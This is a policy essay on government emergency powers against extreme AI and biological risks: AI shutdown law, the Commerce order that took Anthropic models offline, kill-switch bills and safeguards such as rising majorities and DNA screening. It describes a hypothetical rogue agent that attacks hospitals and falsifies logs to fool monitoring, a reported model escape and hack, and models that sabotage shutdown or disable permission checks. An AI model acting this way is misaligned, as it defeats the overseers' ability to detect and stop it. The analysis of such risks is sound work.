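Many voters already want governments to act on AI, so it is doubtful that democracies will fail to respond within their normal limits, as the general argument for extreme measures assumes. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

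These numbers are evidence against the idea that voters ignore distant and unfamiliar dangers. The resistance in Washington comes largely from elected politicians. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he has described AI as a race that America must win. If Congress passed a ban over his objections, it might be doing what the majority wants.

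The polls are good evidence that voters would accept stronger regulation, but much weaker evidence that they would support either of these bans. Someone can think that AI is moving too fast without wanting to send researchers to prison or bomb a foreign data centre. The polls did not ask people to choose between a slower pace and new medicines, or whether they would accept software that scans their conversations. Even a direct question about banning superintelligence might confuse people, since Trump now uses the word for AI in general.

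American polls also don't show whether people elsewhere would consent. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Under the draft agreement, a Brazilian who wanted faster progress would be subject to limits set by the United States and China, which no Brazilian election could change. Chinese citizens could not vote on the limits either. The drafters accept this concentration of power because those two countries lead in AI and no agreement could work without them. They may be right about what is practical, but people in other countries would still have little say.

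In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". On this view, voters should have a say before anyone builds such a system, and a company that goes ahead without asking them is overriding the majority.

Even if most voters wanted a ban, it would most burden a small group of researchers who could never outvote the majority. Christiano's principle that equal respect limits what a majority may do would protect these researchers too. A majority may outlaw a field of research, as it can outlaw making nerve gas, but police should still have to show a judge evidence against a particular scientist before searching that scientist's home.

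## Government powers to shut down AI in an emergency

A shutdown order is much closer to a classical emergency power than a ban on large training runs is. It stops one system that is already running, usually because something has gone wrong, whereas a ban restricts a whole industry for years. Congress has not created a shutdown power for AI, so a president who wanted to stop a system immediately would have to rely on statutes meant for other dangers.

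### Calling AI an emergency and declaring one

In early December 2026, Senator Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that the speech changed no law, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Giella, in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him as saying he would "rather be safe than sorry". He was asking Congress for an ordinary vote to pass his bill banning superintelligence, which had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. He plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, though the president could still veto it.

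A president who declares an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 draws his powers from other statutes, which he must name. The Act itself gives him no power over an AI company. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto the resolution. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the American hostages in Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it 45 years later.

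The emergency statute presidents invoke most often is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets them block or prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest, in order to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. If a foreign company's model were attacking American banks, the president could plausibly forbid Americans to do business with that company. The Act would be much harder to apply to an American model that had escaped in Virginia, because the threat would come from inside the country. The Act also exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, and an AI company could argue that its model's answers are also information.

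The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in February 2026. Trump had used it to put tariffs on goods from almost every country, relying on its power to "regulate" imports. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled six to three that this power did not include taxing them. Three of the six justices in the majority added that a president who claims a power of such economic importance needs clear authorization from Congress. A president who used a vague phrase in an old statute to shut down an AI model that millions of people rely on would face the same objection.

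The ruling still leaves some room. The Act expressly lets the president "prohibit" certain transactions, so cutting foreigners off from an AI model is closer to its wording than imposing tariffs. The government had also collected the tariffs for about a year by the time the Court ruled. A shutdown might need to last only a week, so a president could stretch the law to order one and end it before the Supreme Court heard the case.

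The Defense Production Act is a poor fit for the opposite reason. Congress designed it to get things made, though it also lets the government allocate scarce materials and facilities. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 order that made AI developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. During its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use the Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. A lawyer might argue that the allocation power lets the president reassign a data centre from a dangerous model to another customer, but the tariff ruling gives judges good reason to be sceptical.

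A president could also act without any statute. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

### The letter that took two models offline

The closest thing to an emergency shutdown so far came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used none of the laws described above. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.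 According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), both models were offline by the end of the day.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies the order as an "is informed" licence requirement. Under this part of the export rules, the department can notify a single company by letter that particular exports now need a licence. The department sent this letter secretly and without warning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the letter, and Bloomberg published it four days later.

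It is unclear whether the order was lawful. When someone in Paris uses the model, it stays on its server and only text crosses the border. The Harvard Law Review essay says the law is unsettled on whether the company has then exported anything. If it has not, the department may have claimed a power it did not have. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public notice and court review, which makes them attractive to officials who want to act quickly and hard for companies to challenge.

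The department lifted the controls later in June. One letter had removed two models worldwide within a day, which could encourage someone who wants the government to be able to act fast. But the letter worked because Anthropic obeyed, and it cut off American users only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. If Anthropic had checked passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 to look for security flaws. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

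### Why officials cannot simply cut the power

Ordering a company to shut down its AI system is no use if the company has lost control of it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's power fast enough, though people often assume the government could.

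In one hypothetical scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

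Cutting the electricity is the last of six possible responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly. In this scenario the earlier ones fail or take too long:

1. **Noticing the problem.** The false logs hide it.
2. **Revoking the agent's access.** It has created credentials that nobody has a full list of.
3. **Switching off the model.** The original developer has no control over the firm's adapted copy.
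4. **Closing the data centre.** The operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach, and a court order takes time.
5. **Disconnecting it from the internet.** Officials would have to reach many private companies, and a single missed connection could be enough.
6. **Cutting off the grid.** Backup power can keep the building running.

The sixth step also has legal problems. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for disconnecting an industrial customer urgently, or for a danger that starts in one building and harms people thousands of miles away. Federal emergency powers over electricity are mostly meant to keep it flowing. For example, the energy secretary can order power stations to keep running during a shortage. The secretary can also act to protect the grid once the president has identified a grid emergency,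 but that power may not cover an agent that attacks hospitals rather than the grid.

Officials would also have to find the building where the AI was running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller and more numerous than the large clusters that inspectors would watch under a training ban. Even if officials found the building, cutting its grid power might not shut the model down, because the backup supply could keep it running. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own power.

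If private firms will not act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. This route has some promise because American judges already have something like a small emergency power. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order normally lasts at most 14 days. In 2011 a judge used one to let the government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send the infected machines a command to stop. An order to a data centre operator could also cover the backup generators, unlike an order to the electricity company.

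The government would still need evidence and a legal claim, and a judge would find it easier to stop one agent breaking into hospitals than to restrain a whole industry. In November 2026, advocacy groups asked a court to restrain the industry. Their suit, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), alleges that the companies are breaking California law because they cannot prevent their systems from causing catastrophic harm.

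No court can act fast enough in every case. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can move to new machines before anyone detects it and issues an order. They also exclude from their analysis a true civilizational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Gross would expect those officials to admit that they broke the law and let the public judge them afterwards. But they would still need to find the building where the agent was running, and backup generators would still start when they cut the power.

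### Bills that would create a shutdown power

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, partly addresses this gap. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July, days after news that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted the bill passed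 before the new Congress met.

California may act first. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in shutdown capabilities, according to a California State Assembly analysis. He revived the idea in September 2026 after a series of incidents with rogue AI (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified protocols for containing and stopping their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

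Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft, which has by far the narrowest trigger of the three.

| Proposal | What would allow an order | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has happened: a model sabotages an order to shut it down, hides what it is doing from a monitor, escapes control, or unintentionally causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
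| California's recommendations | An "emergency", which the announcement does not define | The state |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control | The federal government, with independent evaluators reporting dangers to the Commerce Department |

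The Kill Switch Act gives the most detail about what happens after an order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

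The bill sets no end date for an order. The secretary must report to Congress, but Congress does not have to approve the order, and nobody has to show after a month that the model is still dangerous. Contrary to Rossiter's conditions, the same official would start the shutdown, hear the first appeal and decide when to end it, unless a court stepped in. A company could find it hard to prove its model had become safe if nobody was allowed to run it.

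Two other proposals would include a shutdown power in broader AI regulation. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that would have created a federal AI agency with emergency powers over developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would let the government block dangerous models and place its own evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could greatly help with the first of Colgan and colleagues' six steps, since an agent would find it harder to fool a second set of observers. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

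A state law may also not reach every copy of a model. California could punish a San Francisco company for refusing to stop its model, but it has no obvious authority over a copy on a server in Ohio.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has a general emergency law that might cover a rogue AI. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through the disruption of communications, energy or health services. These regulations can forbid activities and allow officials to seize or destroy property, so ministers could order a data centre to close immediately. The regulations lapse within days unless Parliament approves them, and expire after 30 days even if it does. British governments have been reluctant to use the Act, and even for Covid-19 they asked Parliament for a new statute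 instead.

The European Union treats a dangerous model more like a faulty product. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. This power is permanent and doesn't require anyone to declare a crisis. It suits a model with weak safeguards, which is how the Commerce Department saw Fable 5. It would be much less useful against an escaped copy, which the provider could no longer recall.

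China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities, with the central government's approval, restrict network communications in a region to deal with a major threat to public security. This power would help with the fifth step on the Brown list, which American officials would find difficult. The government can also easily use it against people. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, before this law existed, the authorities cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months.

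### Vague triggers and narrow ones

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Nobody knows what the first real loss of control will look like, so vague conditions for a shutdown are useful, but they are also dangerous because a government can use them against a company it dislikes.

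One of the Kill Switch Act's four triggers, a "loss-of-control scenario," is very broad. It includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also includes a model that alters a safety restriction without permission. Suppose a programming assistant turns off a permission check so that it can finish a task. Nobody is hurt, and an engineer turns the check back on ten minutes later. The secretary could still find that a covered incident had occurred. If every large company's models sometimes do this, the secretary will always have grounds for an order and can choose which company receives one.

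This danger is realistic, since a federal judge found this year that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The bill requires any action to be proportionate to the incident, so a court should reject a complete shutdown over one permission check. But the company would have to comply before it could contest the order, and it might lose customers in the meantime.

Lieu could reply that incidents that cause no harm are the ones worth acting on. A model that has learned to sabotage its own off switch may not kill anyone until it is too late to stop it, so a law that required ten deaths in every case would keep the government from acting on the early warning.

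Anthropic's narrower trigger would make it much harder for the government to invent a pretext. Critics cited in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) call the draft autocratic and say it would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. That is partly unfair, because the government could act on a risk of deaths without waiting for 50 people to die. Stronger objections are that a company wrote the limits on the government's power over companies like itself, and that the draft would let AI companies pay the evaluators who report on them, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

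The word "risk" also makes the rule much less exact than it looks, because it leaves unclear how likely the damage must be. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2 per cent chance of helping someone cause $200 billion of damage this month. The expected damage is $4 billion, four times the threshold, but most likely there will be no damage. One judge might call that a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion, and another might find it too speculative to justify an order.

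Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. That is reasonable when a company is deciding whether to release a model next month, but it could be too slow if an agent had escaped. An agent that doubled its number of copies every six hours would go from one copy to 4,096 in 72 hours.

The Kill Switch Act could also fail to cover real events. Its triggers apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the model got out, but a bill introduced days after that incident should cover such cases explicitly.

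The bill might also miss the agent in the Brown scenario. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, so the mid-sized firm running the agent would probably be exempt unless the secretary changed the definition. The original developer might be covered, but it can't switch off the firm's copy. Anthropic's draft lists cyberattacks and models that evade control, but a few hundred ransom payments might not add up to $1 billion, and evaluators would have nothing to report until somebody noticed the false logs.

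## Safeguards for emergency measures against extreme risks

The AI Kill Switch Act would give one official the kind of control over an emergency that Rossiter wanted to divide. Later writers have worked out in more detail how to divide it. Some worry that an emergency measure might harm innocent people by mistake, others that rulers might use it for their own purposes or that it might never end.

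### Majorities that grow with each renewal

Many constitutions let a legislature renew a state of emergency by the same majority every time. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that successive renewals require larger majorities. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require approval from 60 per cent of legislators, the two after that 70 per cent, and any further extension 80 per cent.

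Suppose the country in the recipe case has 300 legislators, and the ministers want to keep holding suspects without charge.

| Time of vote | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one week | 151 | 280 | Two more months |
| After two months | 180 | 262 | Two more months |
| After four months | 210 | 241 | Two more months |
| After six months | 240 | 237 | The emergency ends |

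Ackerman thinks the majority required to extend an emergency should rise over time, because six months in a cell disrupts a life far more than a week does. At the last vote, 63 members can end the emergency even if the other 79 per cent of legislators still support it. He expects some legislators to change sides, since someone who has already voted yes twice can vote no without looking weak on security. A government that will soon need its opponents' votes also has a reason to use its powers gently.

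After an emergency lapses, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall in the same two-month steps. This would stop a government from letting each emergency lapse briefly and then declaring another, as Egypt's did after 2017.

Ackerman also wants the opposition to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with complete and immediate access to government documents. The committees would decide what to tell other legislators and the public. This helps when the danger has to be kept secret. Twelve legislators could read the evidence about the recipe, and most of them would gain politically from exposing a false alarm. If the recipe were real, they would also have a reason to keep it secret, because voters would blame them for a leak.

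The scheme offers less protection against sudden dangers. The ministers have six days before the group publishes, so they could search all 60,000 homes before anyone voted. The election would come after seven weeks in which the government had needed only a simple majority, and it could still campaign as the country's saviour.

The scheme has the opposite problem when a danger lasts, because a fifth of the legislature could end a protection that everyone still needed. Ackerman designed it for occasional terrorist attacks. He thought these might kill millions but would leave an established democracy standing, so the greater danger was that its government would become too strong. He writes that a grant of unlimited power "may well be a plausible response" to a threat to the state's existence. Civilizational devastation falls between these two cases. A pathogen that killed 15 per cent of the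 population would probably leave most governments in place, and their citizens would still have to live with any powers those governments had acquired.

Ackerman anticipates the objection that officials who have an emergency procedure will use it for moderate crises. He replies that leaving the problem to judges works only if serious emergencies are very rare. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), oppose any departure from ordinary constitutional law in times of danger. Their concern is reasonable, since Ackerman would let the government detain people without even reasonable suspicion.

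Vermeule, who favours deference to the executive, makes a more practical objection in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011). He argues that the political conditions that make such a safeguard seem necessary also make it unlikely that politicians will adopt it or that it will work. South Africa is a partial counterexample. After decades of abuse under apartheid, it adopted a constitution that requires 60 per cent of the National Assembly to keep renewing an emergency. But Ackerman notes that the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, more than the 240 needed.

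### What happens when a power expires

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes legislators vote, but they may not know how the power is being used. Section 215 of the Patriot Act had an end date, and Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011 while the public did not know that the NSA was using it to collect telephone records in bulk. By the next renewal date, in 2015, Edward Snowden had revealed the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave opponents a chance to end the programme, but they could use it only because of the leak.

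Renewal can also become routine. When Ackerman wrote, Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its creation, and its parliament could extend the emergency each year by a simple majority.

Poland's constitution sets a stricter limit. An emergency can last ninety days, with one extension of up to sixty, and must then end even if the danger continues. Ackerman warned that such a gap between the law and real conditions invites officials to break the law. In 2021 the Polish government declared an emergency on the border with Belarus, where thousands of migrants were trying to cross. Shortly before the extension ran out, the government found a legal way round the limit when parliament changed the border law to let a minister continue keeping journalists and aid workers out.

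In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, South Africa's government avoided the constitution's rules for states of emergency by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it one month at a time, and the government kept it in force for two years without ever needing a 60 per cent vote in Parliament. Sunset clauses and rising-majority requirements therefore need to cover similar powers in other laws, or a government will choose the law with the fewest conditions.

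### Rights that no emergency suspends

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights limits what a government may do however many legislators approve. Even in an emergency, a state may never:

- take life arbitrarily
- torture people, treat them cruelly, or experiment on them without their consent
- enslave anyone or hold anyone in servitude
- imprison people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract
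- punish people for something that was not a crime when they did it
- deny that someone is a person in the eyes of the law
- suspend freedom of thought, conscience and religion

The Human Rights Committee explains that some of these rights are on the list because suspending them could never be necessary. No emergency requires a government to jail debtors, for example. The Committee also considers other prohibitions equally firm, including those on hostage-taking, collective punishment and secret detention, and says courts must keep presuming people innocent.

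The ministers could not torture a suspect to find the last copy of the method, or make it a crime to have read the method last year. But the list does not include privacy, liberty, free movement or free expression, which are the rights that surveillance, detention and publishing bans restrict. People subject to these measures therefore have to rely on the tests of necessity and proportion.

Article 4 permits a measure only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". The Committee applies this limit to how long the measure lasts, how large an area it covers and what it lets officials do. If analysts learned on the second day that the group was in one district, the police would have to stop searching the other. Once they had caught the group, they would have to stop searching the remaining district too, unless they still had reason to think a copy was hidden there.

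Article 4 also forbids emergency measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex, religion or social origin. After the September 11 attacks, the British government derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights, which has similar rules, so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the government by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency. But the government had left British suspects free, including some who were just as dangerous, so the judges did not believe that detaining only foreigners was strictly necessary. They had no power to free the detainees, but Parliament replaced the law a few months later.

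That ruling depended on an independent national court. The Human Rights Committee can question governments and publish criticism, but it cannot make them comply. It complains that states have often sent incomplete notices of derogation or none at all.

A permanent surveillance system would have great difficulty meeting the conditions for derogation. The Committee says that derogations must be exceptional and temporary, and that a state's main aim must be to return to normal. Derogation also requires a threat to the life of the nation, which an undiscovered technology does not yet pose. Bostrom's system would therefore have to qualify as an ordinary restriction on privacy, and a government would have to persuade judges that permanent surveillance of everyone was reasonable.

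### Emergency measures that are meant to last

Some governments use emergencies to make changes that they do not intend to reverse. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos call these measures transformative. Under traditional emergency law, a measure must be proportionate to the goal of restoring the conditions that existed before the emergency, a test that transformative measures fail almost by definition. Chachko and Linos propose that courts in stable democracies instead ask whether a measure has broad support across parties and institutions, and whether it avoids placing a disproportionate burden, even indirectly, on vulnerable groups. They would still require a time limit.

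The framework has been tested on three American cases. President George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes because the president-elect and the leaders of both parties supported it, even though Congress had not explicitly authorized it. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student debt both fail. Several European Union measures pass because nearly all of the 27 member states, with governments from across the political spectrum, agreed to them.

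Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian campaign group, called the consensus test "arbitrary and amorphous". They also objected that fear can create agreement in a crisis, and that the framework relies on a benevolent dictator. Chachko and Linos reply that courts would apply it on top of existing constitutional limits, and that the rule protecting vulnerable groups guards against frightened majorities.

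Requiring emergency measures to burden everyone equally would guard well against measures like the internment of Japanese Americans, which was popular in 1942 but burdened one ethnic group, but it would do little to prevent universal surveillance. If leaders of every party were terrified of a new pathogen, they could agree to make everyone wear a surveillance device, or "freedom tag", and the equal burden would count in the system's favour. The older proportionality test would at least require them to explain why no milder measure would work. Any time limit would still apply, but people who have paid for a worldwide system and come to depend on it may not be willing to let it expire.

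### Systems that need several keys

Structured transparency uses technology to control who can learn what, generally by having a computer answer approved questions without revealing the data behind the answers. It includes the safeguards Bostrom suggests for surveillance, which require the consent of several independent parties and let each official see only what the job requires.

Splitting a key among several people can enforce the consent requirement mathematically. To let any two of them recover the key, a computer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each person a different point on the line. A person with one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height, but two people can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. To require *k* people, the computer uses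 a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, such as a parabola for three people.

Suppose five bodies hold shares of a key and any three can together unlock a recording. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five would cut this to 0.001 per cent. But if each also had a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in a crisis, requiring all five would leave officials unable to open the recording 41 per cent of the time. And if one president appoints all five, their chances of being corrupt are no longer independent, and most of the protection disappears.

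Parts of this already exist. ICANN, which manages the internet's system of names, keeps a master key that can be used only when at least three trusted volunteers gather. In Boston, employers have pooled encrypted payroll data so that researchers could measure the gender pay gap without seeing any company's records. Nobody has built anything similar for continuous video of billions of people, and computing on encrypted data is still much slower than ordinary computing.

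Apple came closer to Bostrom's idea in 2021, when it announced software that would check photographs on iPhones for known images of child abuse. Apple could not have decrypted anything until an account had about thirty matches. The software would have looked only for images listed by at least two child-protection organizations in different countries. Critics warned that governments could make Apple search for political images instead, and the company dropped the plan in December 2022. Cryptography can restrict a system to approved searches, but people still decide which searches to approve. A safer design would require the same independent key holders to agree before anyone changed what the system looked for.

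### Watching DNA orders instead of people

Governments can avoid some of these problems by monitoring a material that attackers need, much as inspectors would track AI chips under a training ban. One such material is DNA, which laboratories often buy from companies that make it to order. Screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and the company checks who the customer is. One free service, SecureDNA, uses structured transparency to screen orders without revealing them to SecureDNA or revealing the list of hazards to the company.

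Screening DNA orders is meant to close a real gap. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report that in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not checked properly. For years afterwards, screening was voluntary in the United States. A 2024 framework tied it to federal funding, and on 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

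NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report suspicious orders, and keep records for eight years. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must normally block any job that an approved screener has not authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years.

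The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in the House and Senate would cover the whole market, but Congress has passed neither. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January.

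| Place | Legal status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding on federally funded buyers, in stages until October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed law for all sellers, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled in a dispute over genetic modification |
| China | No national rules, though some large companies screen voluntarily |

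Britain may soon go further. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that the country planned tighter controls on the use of AI in making genes. Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to affect other countries too, because Americans buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign companies want their business.

Biologists who welcome the American policy also see ways round it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped to found SecureDNA, as warning that an attacker could order many short fragments from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules do not cover machines already in use, and that people can modify pathogens without synthetic DNA. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft used AI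 to redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them, though after an update the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

Secrecy makes screening more effective. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and 90 per cent of those caught a given order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would succeed 28 per cent of the time, while one who knew which suppliers did not screen would always succeed. This is why Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want policies to keep attackers uncertain about where the gaps are. But secrecy also makes it hard for the public to check how well the system works, so they have to trust the government's testers.

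Mistakes in screening DNA orders do far less harm than mistakes in watching people. A wrongly flagged customer usually has to answer some questions and wait for the order, while a person wrongly detained because of surveillance may spend months in a cell. Screening can also safely be permanent, because a ruler would gain little from it. However, it helps only where an attack needs synthetic DNA, and the method in the recipe case requires no rare materials.

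### Asking citizens which risks to accept

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Voters approved a change to the constitution in 2018.

Cremer and Kemp want the public to help judge extreme risks. They argue that a small, unrepresentative group has shaped the study of these risks, and that the group's values affect what it counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's early definition, for example, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, which many people would call a success. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous to let a few people decide for everyone when nobody is sure which moral theory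 is right, especially since responses to extreme risks can create risks of their own.

Some of the most important questions about emergency powers are moral. In the formula for comparing catastrophe with tyranny, *f* stands for how much worse one is than the other, and a virologist has no special knowledge of that. But 99 randomly chosen people would have to rely on experts to estimate the probability of an attack.

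The main objection is that people could use some true information to do great harm. If each member had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the method, as assumed earlier for legislators, an assembly of 99 would have about a 39 per cent chance of a leak, so no sensible government would show it to them. But an assembly does not need the method to decide how strong the evidence must be before police may search a whole district, or how long they may hold a suspect. It could work from an invented case, in public, years before any real one. A few judges or legislators with security clearance could then apply its rules to the secret evidence.

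An assembly is too slow to help during the six days. It could be more useful for a lasting danger, because a newly chosen group could review a surveillance system every few years, and its members would have no careers to protect. But governments usually treat an assembly's conclusions as advice, so a ruler who wanted to keep the system could ignore them.

### Which failures each safeguard addresses

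| Safeguard | False alarms | Capture by rulers | Failure to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising majorities | Little help before the first vote | Strong once the government needs opposition votes | Strong, unless another law gives the same power |
| Sunset clause | Little help | Weak if the ruler's party controls the vote | Forces a decision, but legislators can keep renewing |
| Article 4 | Courts can review each detention | Strong only with independent courts | Requires an end, but the Committee cannot enforce it |
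| Chachko and Linos's test | Some protection for vulnerable groups | Requires agreement from opponents | Keeps a time limit |
| Structured transparency | Limits what officials learn about innocent people | Strong if the key holders are independent | Little help |
| DNA screening | Mistakes do less harm | Gives a ruler little to capture | Can safely continue |
| Citizens' assembly | Can set standards of evidence in advance | Hard to pack, easy to ignore | Can recommend an end |

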